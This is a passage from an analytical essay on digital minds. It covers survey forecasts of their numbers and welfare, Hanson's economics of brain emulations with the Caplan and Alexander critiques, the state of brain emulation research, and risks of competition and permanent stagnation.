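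Shiller estimated demand by predicting how many people and firms would adopt such systems for each use, and supply by projecting how many AI chips there will be and what share of them might run digital minds. Based on both estimates, there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the 95% interval spans several orders of magnitude. Shiller expects demand to be the limit more often than computing power, because people may not want that many artificial companions.

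In the most likely case, most of the minds would be virtual friends, personal assistants and characters in games. But the expected number of minds, averaged across all scenarios, comes mostly from a few unlikely scenarios with huge populations, made up mainly of participants in simulations and replacements for office workers. These roles are close to the ones that worry people who write about suffering as a by-product. A forecast of the typical future could therefore leave out most of the expected number of minds.

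Neither set of forecasts reaches a cosmic scale. A few billion digital minds would roughly match the human population. Even a trillion would be only about forty times the number of animals now on factory farms, whereas one star could power 10^25 emulated brains. For an s-risk, the population would have to keep growing far beyond what Shiller or the survey's respondents were asked to predict, and a very large number of those minds would have to suffer, even if they were a small share of the total.

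### Would anyone let them suffer?

Caviola and Saad also asked whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall ten years after the first digital mind. The scale ran from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). Of the 52 respondents, 20% expected welfare to be negative overall. The median was 5.0 and the mean 4.4, so the group leaned slightly towards optimism but was far from consensus.

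Optimistic respondents pointed out that designers could build digital minds to enjoy their work, that happier minds might be more productive, and that digital minds might be able to alter themselves to avoid bad experiences. Pessimistic respondents expected owners to treat digital minds as tools, and worried about monotonous work and painful training. Ignorance could make this worse, because people are unlikely to protect minds they don't know they have made. The median respondent thought that only 37% of digital minds would have been created deliberately as digital minds.

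The 65% chance of digital minds by 2100 can't be multiplied by the 20% who expected negative welfare to give a 13% risk of astronomical suffering, because the 20% is a share of respondents, not a probability. Negative total welfare also wouldn't mean astronomical suffering if the population were small, and a huge population could have positive total welfare and still include an astronomical amount of suffering.

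The main argument for optimism is that future people will probably have both the motive and the means to prevent suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, expect that if humanity survives, its descendants will tend to share the considered preferences of people today, including concern for the welfare of sentient beings, and will have the technology to act on them. Few agents want suffering for its own sake, and a rich civilisation could afford to prevent it, much as rich countries can afford anaesthetics. DiGiovanni mentions long-run improvements in health and life satisfaction, and growing concern for other creatures, as support for this sort of view.

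Baumann replies that people tend to choose the cheapest solution to a problem whether or not it causes suffering, as they did with factory farming. Baumann adds that being humane and rich does not protect against malice or an escalating conflict, where somebody creates suffering on purpose or as a threat.

The optimistic argument is strongest where preventing suffering takes few resources, and it hardly applies if an indifferent AI is in charge. Even human control may not help much. In a list on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives only a 52% probability that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering in expectation than uncontrolled AI.

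Specialists also disagree about how likely s-risks are compared with extinction. Daniel argued in 2017 that they are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, because they require only technology that people worried about AI already expect. DiGiovanni, who works on preventing s-risks, thinks the worst ones are much less likely than human extinction. The two views differ partly because DiGiovanni's covers only the worst s-risks. Some prominent effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good) expected future happiness to exceed suffering by a million to one, according to Althaus and Gloor, who consider that far too optimistic. Even at that ratio, a civilisation that settled the galaxy could easily contain enough suffering to count as an s-risk by a fixed standard such as Daniel's.

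A future in which suffering predominates is much harder to reach than extinction. An AI that takes over can cause extinction by using up what people need to live. To make suffering predominate, it also has to create minds that can suffer, and have either a reason to make them suffer or no reason to avoid it. The survey suggests that creating such minds is quite likely to be possible. Nobody has a good estimate for the second requirement, which depends on whether the most efficient way to get something done ever involves suffering. DiGiovanni's ranking therefore seems right for the worst cases, though the evidence doesn't show whether they are ten or ten thousand times less likely than extinction.

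## An economy of emulated human minds: how it would work

How owners treat digital workers will depend partly on the economy those workers live in. The economist Robin Hanson gives the most detailed account of such an economy in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that brain emulations (ems) become cheap, and uses standard economics, physics and social science to work out what would follow. He also assumes competitive markets with little regulation, because economists predict those best. He describes this world without recommending it.

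### Making an em

Emulating a brain takes three technologies, which Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, listed in a talk:

- cheap, fast computers that can do a great many calculations in parallel;
- scans that capture a brain in fine enough spatial and chemical detail;
- a model of every type of brain cell, describing how incoming signals change the cell and what signals it sends out.

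Engineers would use the scan to connect the model cells in the same way as the original ones.

Emulating a mind does not require a theory of intelligence. Hanson, interviewed by the science journalist John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, compared it to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer can try to work out what the program does and rewrite it, or can write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the program unchanged. Writing an emulator requires thorough knowledge of the old machine but no knowledge of the program. In this comparison, the brain's cells are the machine, and the person's skills and memories are the program.

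Hanson expects ems to stay recognisably human because nobody will understand brains well enough to make more than small changes to them. A commenter on one review of the book argued that anyone able to emulate a brain would have learned enough about its parts to keep the intellect and remove the self-awareness. Hanson replied that we know of no self-awareness part that someone could remove while leaving the rest working. If the commenter is right, the wage argument would still hold, but most of Hanson's predictions about how ems live would be wrong.

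### Why wages would fall to the cost of hardware

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) illustrates the wage argument with an emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether it can earn enough to cover its costs. The copy needs no childhood or law school, and it can start out in debt for its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. So she will keep agreeing to copies as long as lawyers earn more than it costs to run another copy, and each new copy pushes the wage down.

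Let w be the yearly wage, r the rent on an em's hardware, e the cost of its energy and cooling, and s the cost of space and everything else it needs. Making another copy pays as long as w > r + e + s, so competition drives the wage down until

w = r + e + s.

Here is an example with invented numbers. 10,000 human lawyers earn $120,000 a year each, and clients always spend the same total on contracts, $1.2 billion a year. An em lawyer costs $12,000 a year to run, including $5,000 for hardware and $5,000 for energy and cooling. The first copy earns $108,000 more than it costs, so lenders quickly fund more. Copying stops when 100,000 lawyers share the $1.2 billion and each earns $12,000, just enough to cover an em's costs. Few humans could live on that, so nearly all the lawyers are ems.

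Now suppose that hardware costs halve. An em then costs $9,500 a year to run, and for a short time each one earns $2,500 more than that. This makes it profitable to create more copies, until about 126,000 lawyers earn $9,500 each. The ems are no better off, because their wages have fallen as much as their costs. The clients get 26% more legal work for the same money.

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Human wages have mostly not followed this pattern for the last few centuries, because economies have grown faster than populations. But factories could produce ems as quickly as any other machine. Bryan Caplan dislikes much of Hanson's book but agrees with this part. He wrote in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published in Bet On It, that the Malthusian model "finally comes into its own" once people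 can copy minds like software.

The argument holds even if most people would refuse such wages. If one good lawyer accepts them, copies of that lawyer can fill every legal job, and lenders would look for such people. The argument does assume that neither ems nor governments limit the number of ems. Hanson thinks a ban on copying in one country would only delay this outcome until another country allowed it.

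"Near subsistence" also covers a wider range of wages than it sounds. Hanson estimates that once 1,000 people have been scanned and 1,000 useful mental tweaks are available, almost all wages will be within a factor of about four of the cost of hardware and utilities. In the example, that would allow a wage of more than $40,000, compared with $12,000.

### Clans, fast minds and short lives

Employers would copy whoever did each job best, so copies of a few people would do most of the work. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. The people originally copied would be about as exceptional as today's heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Everyone would know what a clan such as "George" was like, even when meeting a particular George for the first time. Firms might copy whole teams at once, so that colleagues and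 couples could stay together.

An em can think faster if it runs on more hardware, and Hanson assumes that the cost rises in proportion to the speed. He told Paula Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that ems would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. At the first set of prices above, such an em would cost $12 million a year but do a thousand years of work, so each year of work would cost no more than at human speed. Fast ems would also make good managers. In a firm of 341 people, Hanson suggests, one boss running 21 times faster could replace the top 21 people and would spend much less time in meetings. But very fast ems would notice even the delay of a signal crossing a city, so they would crowd together in a few dense places.

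Most of the work would be done by "spurs", copies that an em makes for a short task and that end or retire afterward. Hanson imagines a plumber who starts the day by splitting into a thousand copies. Each does a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The survivor has the rest of the day off and remembers a life of two-hour working days, although the copies spend about 99% of their combined hours on plumbing. An em that runs for longer becomes set in its ways after a subjective century or so and has to retire. It can then run very slowly at little cost. For example, the $12,000 em would cost $12 a year at a thousandth of human speed.

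The era might last only a year or two by the calendar, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years. Hanson doesn't claim to know what would come next.

### Would the workers be docile slaves?

In his Econlib review, Caplan mainly complains that Hanson's book isn't rigorous. He says Hanson keeps inferring what ems would do from what people usually do, even though Hanson also says ems would be copies of a tiny, hand-picked sample of people. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't pick the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics who serve without complaint.

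Caplan also expects most ems to be slaves. In another post for Econlib (2016), he argued that an owner could make a few dozen copies of a worker, threaten them with death and see how much they could do. The owner would then know how much to demand from all the other copies, on pain of torture. In *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, Caplan adds that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources on frightening them.

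Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and that nobody gets good work out of them by threatening them with pain. Threats seem to help only with routine physical labour. In *The Future of Slavery*, a review of the economics of slavery on the same blog, he noted that slaves made up only about 10% of the population even in the Roman Empire. He also found that docility goes with neuroticism, which makes people less productive. He points out in his book that low wages leave little profit in owning anyone. In the example, a slave's work would sell for $9,500, which is also what the slave would cost to run.

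That last point is weaker than it looks. If threats made ems even 10% more productive, slave owners could undercut free ems, who could not lower their wages any further. The dispute therefore depends on whether coercion raises productivity in skilled jobs. Hanson has more evidence than Caplan, but all of it concerns humans, who can run away, sabotage the work or die. It may not apply to ems, because an owner could delete a rebellious em and start again from the previous day's copy.

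Hanson and Caplan tried to measure how much of the book depends on this. Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages, and Caplan judged the claims there 80% wrong. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson reported that he counted 63% from Caplan's verdicts, or 31% without the disagreements about docility. This dispute doesn't affect the wage result, because competition pushes the price of an em's work down to what the em costs to run, whether the em or its owner collects the money.

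### How fast the economy would grow

Hanson expects an em economy to double every few weeks, partly on historical grounds. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he divided human history into three eras, each with a fairly steady growth rate.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
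| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

If the next era brings a similar jump, growth will become 60 to 250 times faster, cutting the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's own range, a week to a month, is shorter and closer to the results of his earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998). That paper estimated that industry's underlying doubling time is only 6.3 years, because the change from farming to industry is still going on. This implies a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

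The sample is very small, and Hanson himself calls the pattern a weak clue. The paper's 54 estimates of world output contain only two jumps between economic eras, or three if we count the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human economies. Only two population estimates cover the period before 10,000 BC. The result also depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hanson fitted a second curve to the same data, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, and it gave possible doubling times from about 18 days to four years. Karnofsky points out in *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, on Cold Takes, that the same history could be one continuous acceleration, in which case there may be no separate jumps to extrapolate from.

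His other, better reason is about how growth works. Today a factory can make machines quickly, but the people who use them take twenty years to raise and train. If factories could make workers too, human reproduction would no longer limit how fast the economy could grow. Hanson's book mentions a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times longer per part, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks.

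Caplan calls Hanson's claim that the economy would double every month his "single craziest claim". He argues that zoning rules alone could prevent it, as could shortages of raw materials or good locations. He would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate. Hanson replies that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world.

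That is a good answer to the claim that the obstacles are permanent, but it doesn't show that mines, power stations and chip factories could all double every month. An economy can't keep growing faster than its scarcest essential input. Hanson's own formal model gives much slower growth. A commenter on Overcoming Bias quotes its result as 45% a year with machine intelligence, which would double the economy every 18 months and is still about ten times the growth rate without it. The wage argument requires only that people can make copies faster than the demand for work grows, so it doesn't depend on either figure.

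### Humans living on capital

Humans couldn't live on an em's wage, but at the start they would own everything else, including the land, companies and computers. Hanson expects their investments to grow as fast as the economy. If the economy doubled every month, $10,000 would become about $41 million in a year. If it doubled every 18 months, the $10,000 would become about $16,000, too little to retire on. Someone with no savings would have nothing in either case. In 1994, Hanson suggested that people could sell shares in their future wages before ems arrived and buy other assets, or that governments could tax ems and compensate those who lost out.

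In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It), Caplan estimates that only about 2% of Hanson's book is about biological humans, though they are the ones its readers care about. Hanson defends this by saying that very little happens to them in a year or two. Caplan also finds it odd to call biological humans marginalised, since nobody would use that word for foragers if they owned 90% of the world's assets today.

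He has a more serious worry about whether they would keep those assets. Ems would live through so many generations in a single human year that small risks would add up. Suppose each generation has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and that a hundred generations pass in a year. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%.

Hanson compares humans to today's pensioners, whom nobody robs en masse, partly because everyone relies on the same laws. He calls this only "a reasonable hope". Caplan's calculation treats the risk from each generation as independent, which overstates the danger if successive generations are copies of the same few hundred people with the same reasons to leave humans alone. Caplan also admits that his two criticisms are in tension, since humans have little to fear from ems if ems are as docile as he expects.

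### Copyable workers that are not emulations

Much of the economics would still apply even if ems never arrive, or arrive after other AI has taken most of the jobs. In his 2012 talk, Hanson derived the population explosion, the fall in wages and the retirement of humans from the single assumption that factories can make easily copied machines that replace people at work. He needed emulations only for predictions about personality and social life.

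AI agents already fit part of that description. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimated that chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once. Epoch also found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the hardware costs in the lawyer example would halve in slightly more than three months.

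The cost of using an AI agent limits what a human can earn for the same work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, proves a version of this for an economy in which computers can do every kind of work. If replicating a person's work takes c units of computing power, and each unit adds A to output, the person's wage can't stay above A × c. As computing power grows, labour's share of income tends to zero.

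Yet Restrepo concludes that average wages would be higher than before such AI existed. If a few workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as they used to, they would produce as much as before. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, which can't happen in a market that already uses everyone efficiently. So on average, workers must earn at least as much as they used to.

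The argument works only if labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs, as Restrepo acknowledges. Workers in the zone would also need land, energy and metals, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a commentary on the paper, think the gains to workers are much less certain. Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guesses that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Whether a person could live on the new wage depends on whether food, housing and power get cheaper as fast as computing does. Ems wouldn't face that problem, because most of their cost of living is computing.

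Other kinds of AI might also replace people less evenly than ems would. An em can do roughly what a human can, so once ems are cheaper at one job, they are probably cheaper at nearly all of them. Hanson told Klein that machines very unlike humans leave more room for both to have work. While AI is good at some tasks and poor at others, it can raise pay for the tasks it can't yet do, as car factories raised the pay of car designers. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, human wages rise at first as computers improve, and can then fall once computers do most jobs.

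The growth argument also applies to emulations, with the same uncertainty about speed. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour very effectively, because more machines produce more output, which pays for more machines. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that this depends on a knife-edge assumption, because growth eventually slows if each addition to the stock of machines yields even slightly less than the one before.

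Restrepo's model gives fast growth without an explosion. If AI does scientific research as well as production, output grows at the rate

g × (1 + 1/β),

where g is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If computing power doubled every year and β were 1, the economy would double every six months. That is about thirty times as fast as now, but still only a sixth of the speed that Hanson assumes in his book.

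## Whether emulations will come first, and whether their world would be bad

Hanson's predictions about clans, spurs and retirement apply only if ems arrive before some other kind of AI takes most jobs. That order now looks unlikely. His world is still worth judging, because people may create ems later, and because much of the dispute over em life concerns what competition does to minds of any kind.

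### Where brain emulation stands

Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for emulating whole brains in 2008, when the idea was largely theoretical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the progress since then and keeps the roadmap's distinction between a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain, and an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

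Researchers usually map a brain's wiring, or connectome, by slicing a dead brain very thinly, photographing the slices with an electron microscope and having software trace each cell from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes. Januszewski and Jain (2026) of Google describe the largest complete map so far in *A connectomics milestone*. The map covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons. Most of the approximate neuron counts below come from the website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

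| Animal | Neurons | Mapped so far |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, about ten times |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 (166,000 with nerve cord) | Whole brain, both sexes |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre: 120,000 neurons, 523 million synapses |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre: 16,000 neurons, 104 of them fully checked |

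The mouse sample is about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and the human sample is just under a millionth of a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 in the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, reconstructing all the neurons in one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

Recording what the cells do is harder. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons simultaneously at single-cell resolution, even in the worm. Electron microscopes show the shape of a connection but little of its chemistry, so anyone building a model from a connectome has to guess a good deal.

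Claims to have emulated a brain can be exaggerated. In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and released a video of the virtual insect walking. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company plans to emulate a mouse within two years. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a reply that the biologist Bing Wen Brunton posted two weeks after the announcement. Her team had connected a model of a worm's brain to a virtual fly's body and trained it to walk like a fly. Since training can produce a fly's walk even with a worm's brain, the walk is little evidence that a model reproduces a fly's brain. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, accepted that the company had not made a full copy of a fly.

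The male fly map set off more demonstrations in September, including a fly that played the video game Beat Saber. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that the fly had learned a single track, couldn't play others and hardly used what it saw. Stanford researchers now plan to collect data over five years to train a "digital twin" of the human brain, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) mentions doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful.

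Most current models also leave out learning. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, points out that they freeze the strength of every connection, so a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but can't form a memory. An emulation that couldn't remember its clients could not replace a lawyer, so it would not lower wages. The rules by which connections change depend on chemistry that nobody can follow at this scale in a living brain, because the sharpest imaging methods destroy the tissue. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might be like the original person after years on a strong drug.

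In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls this optimistic and says it depends on first succeeding with a much smaller brain, and that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives an estimate of "a few decades".

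### Hanson's bets

Hanson has bet Matthew Barnett that ems will come before people build artificial general intelligence (AGI) from scratch. AGI here means AI about as capable as humans at nearly everything.

Hanson has a similar bet with Joshua Fox, to be settled when artificial minds of at least human level first directly control more computing power than ordinary humans do. If ems control more computing power than other AI does at that point, Fox owes Hanson what $3,000 invested in American shares at the time of the bet would then be worth. Otherwise Hanson owes Fox that amount. In borderline cases, they will judge whether the AI is closer to a copy of the cell connections in a particular brain or to the general algorithms in AI journals.

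Hanson's main argument for emulations is that it is very hard to design a complex system from scratch to replace one that is already adapted to its surroundings in fine detail. People rarely replace languages or legal codes that way. The world economy is adapted to human minds, so he expects artificial minds that inherit all the detail of human minds to outcompete those that don't. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen* he adds that ordinary software has an advantage over human minds because it runs on hardware that keeps improving, while they are stuck in brains. Emulation would end that advantage by letting human minds run on the same hardware.

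I think the argument about inherited detail is good, but it favours ems less than Hanson supposed. Language models also inherit a great deal from people, by learning from what they have written, and this doesn't require slicing and scanning a brain. A scan would capture far more, but training that starts from text has already produced AI that can do some research tasks that take a skilled person days. Researchers have had the connectome of the worm C. elegans for nearly four decades and still can't emulate the worm faithfully.

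The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, raised the related objection to Hanson's book that engineers usually build a machine that does a job long before they can copy the biology. Cars don't have artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' plane didn't flap its wings. Alexander also accused Hanson of applying a double standard. Hanson set aside surveys in which AI researchers expected human-level AI in less than 50 years. He relied on informal conversations in which experts said their fields had come 5–10% of the way in twenty years, and concluded that the full distance would take at least 400 years. But he accepted a few enthusiasts' estimate that ems might take about a century, without asking any neuroscientists.

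Hanson seems to have become less definite about whether emulations will come first. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later essay in which he expects AI to dominate the economy within the next few centuries, perhaps as emulations or in "more alien forms". On the Metaculus question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, 71 forecasters gave him a 3% chance around late 2024. The digital minds survey's 15% for brain simulations is higher, but it is the chance that the first digital mind will be a brain simulation, and other AI could take over most work without being conscious.

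### If AI comes first and makes ems possible

Advanced AI might then solve the remaining problems. The 2026 memo estimates that emulation would still take at least a year or so after AGI, because an AI's faster thinking wouldn't make neurons grow faster. Working out the rules that cells follow would take 3 to 12 months, testing the method on mice 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain another 2 to 4 months. If the stages have to happen one after another, the total is 7 to 20 months. Finishing the human scan in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes.

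By then ems would struggle to find work. The memo estimates that running one at current prices would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, at up to five times human speed. Each year the em experiences would therefore cost at least $35 million to $140 million, roughly 3,000 to 12,000 times the $12,000 in the lawyer example. Hardware may well become that much cheaper, but other AI would get cheaper too, and it starts out orders of magnitude cheaper than ems.

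Ems take jobs from humans in Hanson's world, but if other AI came first, they would have to take jobs from AI that does the same work for much less. People might still make ems to outlive their bodies, study the mind, or help a ruler hold on to power. Such ems would have to live on savings or on the goodwill of whoever ran them, much as biological humans would. An economy made up mainly of ems probably requires a ban or some other obstacle that holds back other AI for decades while brain research continues.

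### Would ems have good lives?

Hanson thinks most ems would. They would be poor only in that they would earn little more than their running costs. Virtual food and housing cost almost nothing, ems don't fall ill, and employers would mostly copy people who like hard work. He concedes that ems might reject values his readers hold dear, but asks readers to look at this world as its typical residents would before deciding to prevent it. The shifts from foraging to farming and from farming to modern life also led to ways of living that earlier people would have disliked.

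Alexander accepts that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people who are really happy working eighteen hours a day. But he objects that the society in *Brave New World* also has full employment and plenty to eat. People value other things too, and he thinks they may defend those values even if they can't justify them to an em.

One of his examples is a surgeon whose work never carries over from one day to the next. The hospital lets the em sleep well once and saves a copy. For each shift it runs a duplicate of the saved copy and deletes the duplicate when it gets tired, so every surgeon starts fully rested and none ever sleeps again. The hospital kills several surgeons a day if deletion is death, but not if it is more like forgetting an afternoon. Hanson expects ems to see it as forgetting, and Alexander notes that only some people need to, since those are the ones who will volunteer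 for copying.

The ems' agreement is weak evidence, because an economy that copies only people who don't mind deletion will contain hardly anyone who minds, whether or not there is good reason to mind. Selection for people who enjoy their work is different, because someone who enjoys it is better off. But employers would select for output, and an anxious workaholic may produce as much as a cheerful one.

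Hanson and Caplan argued about slavery largely in terms of whether threats make skilled people work better. Alexander worries about a method that needs no threats. Engineers might learn to adjust ems' minds as drugs now adjust ours, but more precisely and without bodily side effects. They could keep workers permanently on the equivalent of a stimulant, or remove their interest in sex. They could also give employers control of the workers' reward centres, so that an em felt pleasure only when it concentrated on its task. Hanson's evidence that pain is a poor motivator for skilled work doesn't apply to these methods. Alexander expects such ems to end up as "cogs", with no thoughts about anything except the job.

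Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander was a good counterexample. He has a demanding job, writes constantly, and would probably not produce more if a drug stopped his mind from wandering. Breaks make people more productive, a wandering mind notices problems that a focused one misses, and love and friendship help people work together. Employers would therefore have good reason to keep most of the human mind as it is, at least early on, though Hanson offers no assurances about the long term.

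A commenter on Hanson's reply argued that "early on" might be short. If a change lets an em do the same work with 10% less computing power, its copies can take over a whole industry, and whoever made the change can collect a licence fee on all of them. Ems who earn only what they cost to run can't respond by accepting less. So the human mind might survive any one improvement but not a thousand. The outcome depends on whether the cheapest changes remove things that ems value, which nobody can know until someone has made an em.

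Biological humans face a different danger, which is that much faster minds might seize the property they live off. Hanson hopes that a general respect for law would protect them. They would also have allies in retired ems, who would be slow too, rely on savings and worry about confiscation. Today's pensioners have a lot of political influence, and this group might too. Alexander thinks humans could live well on their investments, at least for a while.

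### Could competition remove consciousness?

Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* describes where this process might lead. Uploaded minds that earn more can pay for more copies, so traits that help them earn will spread and those that waste their time will become rare. Humour, dancing, art and play may have helped our ancestors reproduce partly because they were hard-to-fake signs of health and intelligence. An employer who can inspect an upload's records or test a copy of it doesn't need such signs.

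An upload could then save money by outsourcing its arithmetic to a specialised program, and later its face recognition, planning and judgement of character to others. Eventually there might be no whole minds left, only specialised parts that buy and sell each other's services. Consciousness may require the parts of a mind to be integrated in a way that brings no advantage in such a market. In that case the economy would keep growing and have superb technology, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. This outcome would result from a series of small savings, without anyone having chosen it.

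Alexander finds a similar end point, which he calls the Ascended Economy, in the writings of Nick Land. In the example, a company that makes car batteries replaces its workers, its inventor and its chief executive with software. Banks run by software replace its shareholders, and its customers are now lorries that carry raw materials to other such companies. Land welcomes this prospect, but Alexander thinks it pointless.

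Bostrom presented his version as a possibility, not a forecast. One reason to doubt it is that consciousness evolved, so it may do useful work that can't be done more efficiently without it, as Hanson argues about many other human traits. But the best solution for a brain may not be the best for a computer, and AI already does much skilled work, though nobody knows whether it feels anything.

Another reason is that competition squeezes wages much harder than wealth. Suppose that some conscious owners spend 1% of their capital on art and pleasure each time the economy doubles, while everyone else reinvests everything. After 100 doublings, the owners' share will have fallen to

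0.99^100 ≈ 37%

of what it was. By then the economy would be about 10^30 times larger, which, if energy use grew in step, is not far short of the most that all the stars in Bostrom's estimate could power. So there may not be time for competition to eliminate people who spend a little on enjoying themselves. This works only if their property is secure, and it does nothing for those who live on wages.

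Bostrom proposed coordination as the remedy, by a singleton (a single world authority) if necessary. Such an authority could tax minds that had given up everything except work, or subsidise those that hadn't. Separate countries would find this difficult. If protective laws halved one country's growth rate, a rival that started at the same size and doubled every month would be 64 times larger after a year. But a singleton strong enough to stop the process could also lock in a dictatorship.

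All of this assumes that ems are conscious. Caplan complains in Econlib (2016) that Hanson claims to bypass the philosophy of mind but tacitly assumes that ems are as human as we are. If Caplan is right to doubt that ems feel anything, no em can be overworked or wronged, and only what happens to humans matters.

### When an em economy would be a catastrophe

Hanson's em era would last only a year or two by the calendar, so however unpleasant it was, it would be an existential catastrophe only if it permanently spoiled what came next. It would lead to a flawed realization if competition eliminated consciousness, or most of what makes it worth having, and nobody left could reverse this. A permanent economy of conscious, mildly contented workers is harder to judge. Whether it would waste most of the future's potential depends on how much value a vast number of modest lives has in total, and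 moral theories disagree about that.

Suffering doesn't have to last long to count as an s-risk, but there has to be a great deal of it. A trillion ems running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 10^15 years in a single calendar year. If 1% of that time were miserable, it would come to over 400 times as much as animals spend on factory farms each year. If all of it were miserable, it would come to about 40,000 times as much, which might meet Baumann's standard for an s-risk. It would probably not meet Daniel's, since wild animals have been suffering for hundreds of millions of years. An em economy confined to Earth would therefore probably be an s-risk only if most of its workers suffered, but one spread across billions of stars could be an s-risk even if nearly all its workers were happy.

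An em economy could also be an acceptable future, or a very good one. Ems would have to be conscious, mostly glad to be alive, and free to refuse copying or changes to their minds. Humans would have to keep enough property to live on. Somebody would also need the power to change the rules if things went wrong, which is more regulation than Hanson assumes. If other AI comes first, ems would have very little bargaining power because nobody would need their work. Whoever owned the hardware could treat them well for very little money, but would also lose no money by torturing them.

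## Permanent stagnation

Hanson imagines an economy that doubles every month. Progress could also stop for good, short of technological maturity. Bostrom distinguishes three forms of this permanent stagnation:

- In a plateau, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below what is feasible.
- In an unrecovered collapse, civilisation loses much of its present technology and wealth and never gets them back.
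- In a recurrent collapse, civilisation falls apart and recovers over and over until humanity eventually dies out.

The requirement that stagnation be permanent is hard to meet. An economist might call thirty years of weak growth stagnation, but even a thousand-year standstill would take up only a millionth of the billion years for which the Earth may stay habitable. Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief" because he cares mainly about whether humanity ever reaches technological maturity.

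### Why stagnation is hard to keep up

In stagnation, a civilisation's technology stays above the level it needs to survive and below the feasible maximum. Bostrom argues in *The Future of Humanity* that this becomes less likely over longer periods, because in every age there is some chance that the civilisation reaches technological maturity or goes extinct.

This counts most heavily against recurrent collapse. Suppose that each cycle has a 99% chance of leading to another. The chance of a thousand repeats is then

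0.99^1000 ≈ 0.004%.

If a cycle took ten thousand years, a thousand cycles would fill only 1% of the time available. The pattern could continue indefinitely only if the chance of escaping it fell quickly towards zero. That seems unlikely, since each new civilisation could learn from the ruins of the last one.

The collapses would also need an unusual cause, one that is strong enough to bring down civilisation everywhere but too weak to kill everyone, and that returns each time, whatever the next civilisation is like. Bostrom also objects that if civilisation usually went through a thousand cycles with similar populations, only one person in a thousand would live in the first, yet we seem to be in the first. Reasoning from one's own place in history is controversial, so this objection adds only a little to the case against repeated collapse.

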